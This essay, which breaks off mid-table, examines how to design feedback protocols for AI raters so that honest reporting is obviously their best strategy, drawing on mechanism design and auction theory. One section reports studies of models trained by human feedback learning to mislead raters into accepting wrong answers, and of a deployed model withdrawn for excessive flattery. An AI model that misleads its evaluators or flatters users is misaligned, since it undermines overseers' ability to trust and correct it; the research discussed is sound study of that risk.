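# Designing human feedback protocols in which honest reporting is the obviously best strategy for raters

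## What do raters do in AI training, and why might they not report what they think?

Raters are people who judge the outputs of an AI system. The industry also calls them annotators, labellers or AI trainers. They work under a human feedback protocol, a set of rules that determines what they see, which question they answer, how much time they get, what they earn and what the developer does with their answers. Developers rely on their judgements mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would approve of.

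RLHF treats a rater's answer as a statement of what the rater thinks, and often it is. But a rater may be tired, worried about a later reviewer, or hoping the model will turn out a certain way, and a single answer doesn't show whether any of these affected it. Economists who work on mechanism design study how to write rules so that people with private information and their own aims do best by revealing what they know. For raters, the goal would be a protocol in which saying what they think is their best strategy, and in which someone with three minutes per task can see that it is.

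### From one click to a trained model

For example, a rater might see a question about whether two common medicines are safe together, with two answers from a language model below it. Answer A is correct and full of qualifications, while Answer B is short, confident and wrong. The rater clicks A, and the next pair appears.

What remains is a small record. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$: the prompt, the two responses, and a label $Z$ that equals 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The developer gathers a great many of these records and fits a reward model to them, that is, a second model that gives any response a number $r(x,y)$ and so predicts which responses raters would prefer. A common way to connect the numbers with the clicks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

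$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives about 0.73, a prediction that 73 raters in 100 would click A. With these scores, each click on A adds a penalty of $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ and each click on B adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The developer adjusts the scores until the total penalty over all records is as small as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the penalty for that pair is smallest when the gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.0.

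The raters take no part in the next stage. The language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Some developers skip the reward model and update the policy directly from the raters' recorded choices. Either way, no later step checks what the raters believed, so the policy can learn any pattern in their choices, including one caused by the pay rules.

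### Honest reports, and rules that reward them

An honest report states what the rater believes after making the effort the task asks for. This is slightly stricter than the everyday meaning of "honest". A rater who only glances at the first line of each answer and sincerely reports that impression hasn't lied, but the report doesn't meet this definition because the developer asked for a judgement on the whole text. An honest report can still be wrong, as when a rater reads both answers carefully but mistakenly picks the worse one.

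A protocol is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is in the rater's interest under stated assumptions, which can include assumptions about what other raters do. Suppose a platform pays a bonus whenever two raters give the same answer. A rater does best by reporting honestly if the other rater is honest and usually has the same opinion, but does best by clicking the left-hand answer if the other rater always clicks it. In a strategy-proof protocol, honest reporting does at least as well as any other report, whatever other raters do.

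Strategy-proofness is sometimes easy to achieve. With a flat hourly wage and no checks, every answer earns the same, so a rater who cares only about money loses nothing by being honest, but also loses nothing by answering without reading. Most of the difficulty in designing these protocols comes from trying to pay for effort without making it more profitable for raters to give an answer they don't believe.

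### How raters work now

Companies such as Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by experts, now recruit doctors, lawyers and writers, who often write the criteria for a good answer as well as compare answers. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor puts its own average pay at $111 an hour and the average for AI trainers generally at $31. Mercor is recruiting, so it has an interest in making its pay look high. The same article cites workers on LinkedIn who report wages as low as about 3 euros an hour.

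*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer identified by the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer screened her over video, and Mercor then asked her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took several hours, and the results went to reviewers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. It came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between contract and induction, and she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

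This division of labour seems usual. For *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, El Cronista interviewed a school social worker whose team of 40 writes instructions for a model, while a different team reviews the model's answers.

Raters can lose pay for exceeding time limits. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications freelancer says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled, and that the platform withheld pay for work that ran over. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, unpaid training and loss of access to work among the workers' problems. Dagens PS relays one rater's complaint that a platform closed their account for alleged cheating, which the rater denies, and left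 $3,000 of work unpaid.

These accounts from workers, a union and the press give a fair idea of what a rater may be thinking about besides the two answers on the screen. We can't infer from them how common any of this is, partly because people with a grievance are more likely to talk.

### Saving effort, guessing the checker, steering the model

The plainest reason to misreport is to save effort. Liu and colleagues model it with a hidden variable: on each item the rater either takes care, and then answers according to the true preference probability $p$, or doesn't, and then flips a coin. If a share $c$ of the answers are coin flips, the observed share of clicks on A becomes

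$$(1-c)\,p + \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.73$ and $c = 0.4$, the 73 clicks in 100 shrink to about 64, and the fitted gap between A and B falls from 1.0 to 0.57. A still comes out ahead, and it would for any $c$ below 1. Careless clicking blurs the signal without reversing it, at least if it really is random. (A rater who always picks the longer answer is also saving effort, and that habit doesn't average out.)

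Liu and colleagues assume raters have no bad intentions. They attribute low-quality answers to exhaustion and lack of expertise, and expect people to drift towards answers that take less effort when nobody monitors them. They also cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. These rates don't measure laziness, because two careful people can prefer different answers, and preference data usually have no true label to distinguish disagreement from inattention.

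Guessing what the checker wants to see, unlike flipping a coin, can take a lot of effort. A rater whose next contract depends on a reviewer's opinion, and who has only a vague idea of the criteria, has good reason to choose the answer they think the reviewer expects over the one they think is better. Gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in unmarked, can invite the same guessing if the rater believes the answer key is wrong. Suppose 40 raters in 100 click the short, confident answer B because they think reviewers like that style, and the other 60 report honestly. A now gets about 44 clicks, the fitted gap falls to −0.25, and the reward model ranks the wrong answer higher. These 40 reports do far more damage than the same number of coin flips because they all favor B.

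The news accounts make this behaviour plausible, but they don't measure it. It is also hard to catch, because a rater who predicts the reviewer well looks like an excellent rater.

Finally, raters may care about the model itself and distort their reports to steer it. Liu and colleagues cite Hao and Duan (2024) on raters who misstate their preference probabilities to pull the developer's aggregate towards their own interests. Such a rater may well be careful, expert and indifferent to the bonus. Katya had lost her work to ChatGPT and was now teaching a model to do that work, which could have given her a motive, though nothing in 凤凰网's account suggests that she acted on it.

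### Honest error

No payment rule removes honest error. A bonus can get raters to read more, and better recruiting can find raters who know more, but a rule that gets people to report what they believe will still produce false reports when their beliefs are false.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, take their example from an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The raters watched a video. Sometimes the hand was merely in front of the ball, the raters thought it was holding the ball, and they gave it good marks. Lang and Forré separate what happened from what the rater believed happened. Let $R(\omega)$ be how much the rater values a feature $\omega$, such as "the ball is in the hand". The true worth of a stretch of behaviour $\xi$ is

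$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega),$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is the extent to which the feature is really there. The rater, who sees only an observation $o$, reports

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega),$$

with $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ the extent to which they believe it is there. For the robot hand, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The values in $R$ are fine. Lang and Forré propose to model the belief, so that the good mark attaches to grasping, which the rater thought they saw, and not to hovering. The paper is theoretical, and its authors concede that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly.

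Their proposal also gives a reason to want honesty when raters can't be accurate, because it works only if the mark reflects the rater's beliefs and values. If the rater was guessing what a reviewer would like, even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs about the ball would yield the wrong $R$.

It is not always clear whether a rater has made an error or misreported. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list distortions that psychologists have documented for decades: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, anchors skew their numerical estimates, and they stop searching once an option seems good enough. Stopping early could reflect a mental limit or a choice to finish the queue faster. Honest ratings can also teach a model to flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs,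 as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. A rater who sincerely likes being agreed with is reporting honestly when they rate those responses higher.

### When the model learns what convinces people

Honest error gets worse if training pushes the model towards mistakes that raters fail to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The raters, 35 for reading and 10 for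 programming, judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

For reading, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model that imitated human verdicts on this very task and another that they trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which resembled what raters checked in a pilot. Correctness barely rose in any setting. Approval did:

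| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Laziness doesn't explain the rise. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues had also already removed most of the careless raters. They hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then used a training phase to drop those who agreed blindly with the model, submitted ChatGPT-style evaluations or were very careless. This screening removed half the programmers. The headline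 result is therefore about honest error, but the screening gives a small indication of how common effort-saving is among raters.

The pay rule also gave raters a reason to overstate their confidence. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 at "100% confident" and $4 at "75%", a wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thinks a program is 60% likely to work would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting doubt. Claiming certainty pays best whatever the rater believes, even at 50:50. Wen and colleagues designed the rule to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidences as real probabilities. The rule does reward picking the likelier side, and the approval figures mostly depend on that choice. Oddly, when raters accepted more wrong programs after RLHF, they mainly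 reported 75% confidence in the extra ones, not 100%. Perhaps they reported their doubts even though it paid less, or disliked the risk, or never calculated the average pay.

The claim about RLHF itself has since come into serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The policy received only the story's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough to answer the question. A policy in that position can only learn to sound right. They re-ran only the general-preferences setting, with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward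 rose. They did not repeat the human study.

Wen and colleagues reply, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies truncate texts in the same way. The point about time has some merit as a description of hurried supervision, though the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice. It seems fair not to treat the size of the effect as an estimate of what well-run RLHF does. The critique does not undermine the finding that screened and paid raters, using the time they had, accepted most of the wrong answers on the reading task when shown these particular outputs.

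Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in deployed products, through feedback from users rather than paid raters. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that, on research tasks that are hard to check, "human approval does not indicate correctness".

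### Rater error as a design problem

The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, considers a model that produces outputs whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. Raters state preferences about the outputs and may also state how confident they are. They know less about the task than the model does, though weaker AI systems may assist them. The developer then trains the model on their feedback. The agenda asks how the model can still end up producing good outputs, and says, "We think of this as a mechanism design problem". It asks whether developers should weight answers by confidence, pool several raters, let them discuss, give them more time, or have two copies of a strong model criticise each other. The agenda builds on *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell,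 2019), which pointed out that learning values by asking people questions would be far simpler if people answered reliably.

None of the agenda's eight sub-questions about systematic error concerns pay or what raters want. The agenda uses "mechanism" broadly, for any arrangement that gets good information out of fallible people, and it more or less assumes those people are sincere. But its proposals create incentives, intended or not. If the developer gives confident answers more weight, a rater who wants influence has a reason to sound confident.

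Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make the broader case for the Institute in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, but researchers have hardly examined its cognitive and social properties. They see the main task as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more than people can watch and unaided experts can follow. They name five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context; their values differ and conflict; their attention is limited in capacity and speed; they are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise (the paper calls this "limited counterfactual reasoning"); and they can't verify work beyond their expertise.

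Payment rules can address only some of these problems. They can give raters a reason to be attentive and keep people with contested values from exaggerating them, but they can't help a rater who cannot follow the proof. Limited counterfactual reasoning is a problem for the payment rules themselves. Voudouris and colleagues discuss it in relation to supervising AI, but a rater also has to reason about what would have happened otherwise to work out that honesty pays. Obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter condition from economics, tries to spare raters this step.

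## When is honesty obviously the best strategy, and not only provably the best?

Economists call it contingent reasoning when someone compares options one hypothetical case at a time. A rater does this by working out what each answer would earn if the reviewer agreed, if the reviewer disagreed and if nobody looked, then comparing the answers within each case. People are bad at this, and Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defined the situations in which a participant can skip it. Li studied auctions and schemes for sharing out goods. Nobody appears to have published a version for people who rate AI outputs, so applying his results to raters means extending them.

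### Two auctions with the same best strategy

Suppose a bidder values an object at $10, so that winning it for $6 is worth $4 and losing is worth nothing. In an ascending auction, the price rises in steps, and at each step every bidder either stays in or quits for good. The last bidder left wins at the current price. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In theory the two auctions are equivalent, because choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid. The bidder does best by quitting at $10 in the ascending auction or bidding $10 in the sealed-bid one.

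In the ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 gets $0 by quitting at $7. Staying in, with a plan to quit at $10, gives either $0 or a gain, so the worst result of staying is as good as the best result of quitting. Once the price passes $10, quitting still gives $0 and staying can only lead to $0 or a loss, so the bidder can tell when to quit without thinking about the rivals.

Now compare sealed bids of $10 and $11:

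| Highest rival bid | Payoff from bidding $10 | Payoff from bidding $11 |
|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $10.50 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| $12.00 | $0 | $0 |

The $10 bid does at least as well in every row, so it is the best strategy. But the best payoff from bidding $11 is $4, and the worst from bidding $10 is $0. A bidder who knows only the possible payoffs from each bid has no reason to prefer $10, and may think that bidding an extra dollar improves the chance of winning. The extra dollar helps the bidder win only when the price is above $10. Laboratory subjects often get this wrong.

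### The definition

A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where a participant could first deviate from it, the best outcome they could get by deviating is no better than the worst they could get by following it. A mechanism, the economists' word for a set of rules, is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant, whatever their preferences.

To write this in symbols, let $S_i$ be a strategy for participant $i$, meaning a full plan of what to do at every point where $i$ may have to act. Each such point is an information set $I_i$, which contains all the histories $h$ that $i$ cannot tell apart at that moment. Let $\alpha(S_i, S'_i)$ be the set of earliest points of departure, where $S_i$ and a deviation $S'_i$ first prescribe different actions. The payoff $u_i$ depends on the history, the participant's strategy, the other participants' strategies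 $S_{-i}$, the results of chance moves $d_c$ and the participant's own preferences $\theta_i$. Then $S_i$ is obviously dominant if, for every $S'_i$ and every $I_i$ in $\alpha(S_i, S'_i)$,

$$\sup_{h \in I_i,\, S_{-i},\, d_c} u_i(h, S'_i, S_{-i}, d_c, \theta_i) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in I_i,\, S_{-i},\, d_c} u_i(h, S_i, S_{-i}, d_c, \theta_i).$$

The left side (sup) is the best case after deviating, and the right side (inf) is the worst case after keeping to the plan. Ordinary dominance, the property behind plain strategy-proofness, compares averages over chance from the start of the game, $h_\emptyset$:

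$$\mathbb{E}_{d_c}\!\left[u_i(h_\emptyset, S'_i, S_{-i}, d_c, \theta_i)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d_c}\!\left[u_i(h_\emptyset, S_i, S_{-i}, d_c, \theta_i)\right] \quad \text{for every } S_{-i}.$$

Here the same $S_{-i}$ appears on both sides, so the participant compares honesty with lying while holding the others' behaviour fixed, as in one row of the auction table. Obvious dominance requires honesty to do at least as well as lying even if the others behave as favourably as possible after a lie and as unfavourably as possible after the truth.

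The comparison happens at the moment of choice, so the order of questions matters as well as the payment formula. Economists often simplify a design by replacing a sequence of moves with a single private report, but honesty may then no longer be obviously the best strategy, as happens when a sealed bid replaces an ascending price.

Small details can also destroy obvious dominance. *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle* (Chew and Wang, 2022) considers an ascending auction that breaks ties at random. If our bidder quits at $7 and every remaining rival quits at the same moment, the bidder might win the draw and gain $3, whereas staying in might lead to $0. Keeping to the plan is no longer obviously dominant, though the auction hardly looks harder to play. Chew and Wang fix this by letting the bidder consider two cases separately. Staying in is the obvious choice in each,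 because it wins at $7 for certain if all the rivals are about to quit, and quitting earns nothing if they aren't. Their more general standard lets a participant split the possibilities into $k$ cases, and Li's definition is the strictest version, with $k=1$.

### What someone can see without contingent reasoning

Li's first theorem explains in what sense the obvious strategy is obvious. Take a participant who must choose Left or Right while another person makes a choice that the participant can't see. With dollar amounts in place of the letters Li uses, two possible games look like this:

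| | Other person chooses *l* | Other person chooses *r* |
|---|---|---|
| First game: Left / Right | $4 / $3 | $2 / $1 |
| Second game: Left / Right | $4 / $1 | $2 / $3 |

In the first game, Left is the best choice whatever the other person does. In the second game, Right is better if the other person chooses *r*. Someone who can't reason contingently knows only that Left leads to $4 or $2 and Right leads to $3 or $1 in both games. So this person can't tell the games apart, and can't see that Left is dominant in the first.

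Li groups together all the games that look the same to such a participant, with the same possible experiences and the same possible outcomes after each one. He proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game in the group. An obviously dominant strategy therefore remains dominant even if the participant mistakes one game in the group for another. Bidding one's value in a second-price auction does not meet this standard. A bidder who knows only that the winner pays no more than their own bid can't distinguish this auction from one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, where bidding above one's value can be better.

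*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) illustrates the theorem's practical side with an auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. Each station received an offer, which it could refuse and keep its rights. If it accepted, it either sold at that price or received a lower offer. The algorithms behind the offers checked which stations could share a channel, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints. Most bidders couldn't check these calculations, but they didn't need to, because a station could see that it should accept offers above the value of its rights and refuse the rest.

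A rater is in a similar position with a reward model, which is the most encouraging part of Li's work for feedback protocols. The rater doesn't need to understand how the developer trains the model if a short description of what each answer can lead to is enough to show that honesty is best. The description must be accurate and the rater must believe it, because Li's participant knows which outcomes are possible, even though they can't match outcomes to circumstances. If a rater thinks an unpopular answer might get their account closed, the worst outcome they expect from honesty is worse than the designer intended.

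### What an organiser can credibly promise

Li's second theorem shows that some obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry out a choice rule exactly when an organiser who deals with each participant in private can carry it out using only promises that the participant could catch her breaking. Li calls these promises bilateral commitments. The private dealings take a simple form: the organiser sends a participant a question with a list of permitted replies, receives a reply, and then either asks someone another question or announces the outcome.

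The two theorems are closely connected. If the organiser's promise covers only what one participant sees, the organiser can run any game that looks the same to that participant. Honesty is then safe only if it is the best strategy in all of those games, which is the condition in the first theorem.

Suppose a bidder who values an item at $10 bids that amount in a sealed second-price auction, wins, and is told that the second-highest bid was $9.90. The auctioneer may have invented that bid, and a bidder who expects this does better to bid less than $10. In an ascending auction, a dishonest auctioneer can also use fake rivals to push up the price, but staying in up to $10 is still the bidder's best response. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) examines when an auctioneer who could cheat undetected would still choose to follow the rules. Among the revenue-maximising auctions it studies,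 in which only winners pay, the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one with this property.

The theorem separates promises raters can check from promises they can't. If a platform promises 40 cents per item whatever the answer, a rater can check the promise against their earnings. If it promises a dollar when most of five other raters agree with the answer, the rater can't check, because they can't see the other five answers or even confirm that five other people exist. The platform might instead be comparing the answer with a reviewer's opinion, and a rater who suspects this has a reason to guess what the reviewer thinks.

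Unlike Li's participants, who all learn the final outcome, raters learn what they earned but rarely what the developer did with their answers. This makes no difference to a rater who cares only about money. But a rater who cares how the model turns out would want a promise about training, such as equal weight for every answer, and would have no way to catch the developer breaking it.

Organisers also make honest mistakes. Li recounts that the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs once told applicants that ranking jobs truthfully was in their interest when it wasn't, and that Google wrongly advertised one of its auctions as strategy-proof. He thinks both claims were sincere. A developer could make the same mistake when assuring raters that honesty is their best strategy. An independent audit would also give raters a reason to trust the rules, and Li accepts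 that obvious strategy-proofness is too demanding when a trusted third party audits the rules thoroughly and the participants are expert strategists.

The property also gives some protection against raters who coordinate their reports. If a group could all end up better off by departing from honesty together, the first member to depart could get a better outcome than the worst one honesty might bring, and obvious dominance rules that out. This protection does not cover side payments, because Li assumes that the mechanism describes everything that happens between the participants.

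### A rater whose pay depends on a later check

Suppose a rater has to say whether a model's answer about two medicines is correct, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is. A pharmacist will check the answer later. The rater earns a $1 bonus if the pharmacist agrees with the report and nothing otherwise.

Honestly reporting "correct" earns $1 if the pharmacist agrees and $0 if not. Lying by reporting "incorrect" could also earn $1, which is more than the $0 a rater might get for being honest, so honesty is not obviously dominant when the outcomes are amounts of money.

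Whether honesty is even dominant in the ordinary sense depends on how we model the pharmacist. If the verdict is a chance event with the odds the rater has in mind, honesty is dominant, because it earns 70 cents on average and lying earns 30. If the pharmacist is another participant who could say anything, honesty isn't dominant, because a pharmacist who always says "incorrect" would make lying more profitable. This choice doesn't affect whether honesty is obviously dominant, because Li's definition takes best and worst cases over chance moves as well as other people's moves.

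Hardly any bonus for accuracy could make honesty obviously the best strategy. A flat fee does once the rater has read the answer, but it gives the rater no reason to read it.

*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) relaxes the test with an approximate version, in which honesty may fall short of a deviation by at most $\varepsilon$. In the pharmacist's case, $\varepsilon$ equals the bonus, so cutting the bonus from $1 to 5 cents brings honesty within 5 cents of obvious dominance. This gains rather little, because the smaller bonus also gives the rater less reason to be careful. The paper also defines a version "in expectation", and with the $1 bonus, averaging over the verdict would favour honesty by 70 cents to 30.

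Fines could also make honesty obviously the best strategy. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2024) reports an earlier result that any choice rule has an obviously strategy-proof version if the organiser can detect and punish lies with some probability. This requires either very large fines or a large number of participants whose reports the organiser verifies. Large fines seem a poor fit for rating work because the pharmacist can tell that an answer is wrong but not whether the rater lied, so honest raters who made mistakes would be fined too.

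### Letting the rater choose a bet

The difficulty eases if the rater chooses between two tickets. One pays $1 if the pharmacist finds the model's answer correct, and the other pays $1 if the pharmacist finds it incorrect. If we treat the ticket itself as the outcome, each choice has one certain outcome, and a rater who thinks the answer is probably correct prefers the "correct" ticket. The worst outcome of the honest choice is then better than the best outcome of the dishonest choice, so honesty is obviously dominant. The rater's attitude to risk doesn't matter, because the tickets offer the same prize and differ only in the chance of winning it.

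The money and the odds are still the same, which should make us suspicious. If any uncertainty can be counted as part of the outcome, then a sealed bid of $10 is also a sort of ticket, and the difference between the two auctions disappears.

Li allows outcomes to be lotteries only if the organiser runs them as one-time public lotteries at the end, with a draw that participants can observe and verify. Chance moves inside the mechanism still count towards the best and worst cases. A pharmacist's verdict is not such a draw, because a person gives it and nobody knows the odds. Treating a bet on the verdict as an outcome therefore goes beyond Li's text, and his theorems don't justify it.

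It seems reasonable to count a simple bet as an outcome and a sealed bid as a strategy, because they require different reasoning. To choose a ticket, the rater only needs to know which verdict is more likely, and the task already requires a view on whether the answer is correct. To choose between bids of $10 and $11, a bidder has to consider what rivals might bid and what would follow in each case. Experiments are still needed to test whether raters find the choice of ticket obvious.

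The closest published precedent is Tsakas (2019), *Obvious belief elicitation*, on Karni's procedure for finding out how likely someone thinks an event is. Tsakas proves that Karni's ascending version has no obviously dominant strategy, and that a new descending version always has one. Honesty can therefore be obviously dominant when people report beliefs about uncertain events, at least under some procedures.

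The value of each ticket also depends on how items are chosen for checking. Suppose the pharmacist checks 20% of items whatever the rater says. The honest ticket is then worth 14 cents on average and the dishonest one 6, so the rater still does better by being honest. But a developer might prefer to check "incorrect" reports more often, and send the pharmacist half of them but only a tenth of the "correct" ones. The honest ticket is then worth 7 cents and the dishonest one 15, so the rater does better by lying. A developer could avoid this by drawing the items for checking before the rater answers and revealing the draw afterwards, which would also bring the scheme closer to Li's public lottery. The pharmacist should not see the rater's report, in case it sways the verdict.

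### Stricter and looser standards

A strategy can be obviously dominant under Li's definition and still be hard to find. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win and no other strategy can do better, yet players often miss it. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, attribute the problem to Li's assumption that participants can plan all their own future moves. Pycia and Troyan instead limit how far ahead a participant can plan, and take best and worst cases over the participant's own unplanned moves as well as everyone else's moves.

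They call a mechanism one-step simple if it still works when the participant can plan only one move ahead. The ascending auction is one-step simple. At $7 our bidder can plan to stay in now and quit at the next price, and can see that this is at least as good as quitting immediately. By revising the plan in the same way at each new price, the bidder reaches $10 without any long-range plan. Ferraioli and Ventre are more pessimistic about unplanned moves. In their version, a bidder has to worry about foolishly staying in later at a price above the object's value, so the ascending auction can fail.

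If the participant can't plan ahead at all, the standard becomes strong obvious strategy-proofness. Pycia and Troyan show that mechanisms that meet it essentially give each participant one choice from a menu, like buying or not buying at a posted price. When the menu has three or more options, participants get what they pick. With two options, other people may still influence the result in a limited way. For example, a rule might give A to someone who picks A, and give B to someone who picks B if a colleague consents and A otherwise. Someone who prefers B risks nothing by picking it. In an ordinary majority vote between two candidates, either candidate can win whichever way a person votes, so honest voting is not obviously dominant, as Chew and Wang note.

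In a pairwise comparison, a rater who picks Answer A receives whatever the pay rule attaches to that choice, not Answer A itself. The tickets turn the comparison into a true menu, in which the rater receives the option they pick. This works only if each item is independent of the others. If the platform drops raters whose accuracy over a month falls below a threshold, each choice affects later ones and the rater has to plan ahead again.

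*Obvious manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) sets a weaker standard, requiring only that no profitable lie be obvious. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best case is better than the best case of honesty, or its worst case is better than the worst case of honesty. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) explains that this standard assumes people tell the truth unless a lie is obviously better in this sense.

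The pharmacist bonus passes the test because both reports can earn anything from nothing to $1. The pay rule that Wen and colleagues used for judging programs fails because the most a rater who was 75% confident could earn by claiming certainty was more than twice the most they could earn by telling the truth. The rater could see this without calculating any probabilities. The test is easy to pass, but applying it would have revealed this problem before anyone used the rule.

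### What the definition leaves out

Li names two kinds of difficulty that his definition ignores, the first of which is framing. He points out that any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, however hard the questions are, because each question has a fixed correct answer. Likewise, if the answer key for a gold question is right, giving the right answer is obviously dominant, but a rater who has misread the question can't tell which answer that is. The rater's honest report then differs from the obviously dominant one. Careful wording, more time or a better-qualified rater might help, but obvious strategy-proofness is unrelated to all three.

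The other difficulty is finding the strategy. The definition concerns how a given strategy compares with its alternatives, and a participant could be able to make every such comparison correctly yet never think of the strategy. Li answers that the designer can draw attention to it. A rating platform could add a line above the two tickets advising raters to pick the verdict they think more likely, and print the payout on each ticket so that raters can check the advice.

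## Do people choose the best strategy more often when it is obvious?

The American medical match now uses an algorithm that is strategy-proof for all practical purposes, and the organisers prominently advise applicants to rank jobs in the order they prefer. In a survey cited in Li's 2024 review, 17% of applicants still said they had submitted a different order. Medical students who had recently been through the match also took part in an experiment with the same algorithm and money at stake, and 23% of them misreported. Correct advice evidently doesn't persuade everyone, even when they are highly educated and the decision matters to them.

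In a laboratory, the experimenter sets what each outcome is worth to each participant, and so can see who misreports. In 1987 Kagel and colleagues had subjects bid for virtual prizes 30 times. The price matched what honest bidding would have produced in 76% of the ascending auctions, but in at most 20% of the second-price sealed-bid auctions. The experiment was small, with two groups playing each format.

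### Li's three pairs

Li ran a larger test at Ohio State University in 2015, with 144 students in 36 groups of four. He compared three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair use the same choice rule, so honest participants would get the same result from either, but honesty is obviously dominant in only one of them. The instructions for both had similar lengths and reading levels, and neither mentioned dominant strategies nor recommended a way to play.

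The first pair was the ascending auction and the second-price sealed-bid auction. Each student knew what the prize was worth to them, between $10 and $130, and the winner kept the difference between that value and the price. The second pair added a rule the students had probably never seen. To win, the highest bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by at least a random amount X, between $0 and $3, and the winner paid the second-highest bid plus X. Students learned X only after the auction ended.

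The third pair used a serial dictatorship, in which people choose goods in order of priority. Four players divided four money prizes, which ranged from nothing to $1.25 and were worth the same to everyone. In the obvious version, players took turns in order of priority, each picking one of the remaining prizes. In the sealed version, they privately ranked the prizes, and a computer went down the order of priority and gave each player the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. Ranking the prizes by value is the best strategy in the sealed version too, but it takes contingent reasoning to see this, because a player who swaps the top two might get the second-best prize, while a player who ranks honestly might get only the third-best.

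Each group played ten rounds of each game it was assigned and saw results after every round. For the auctions, the table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly. For the serial dictatorships, it gives the share of games whose outcome differed from the one honest play would have produced.

| | Rounds | Sealed version | Obvious version |
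|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
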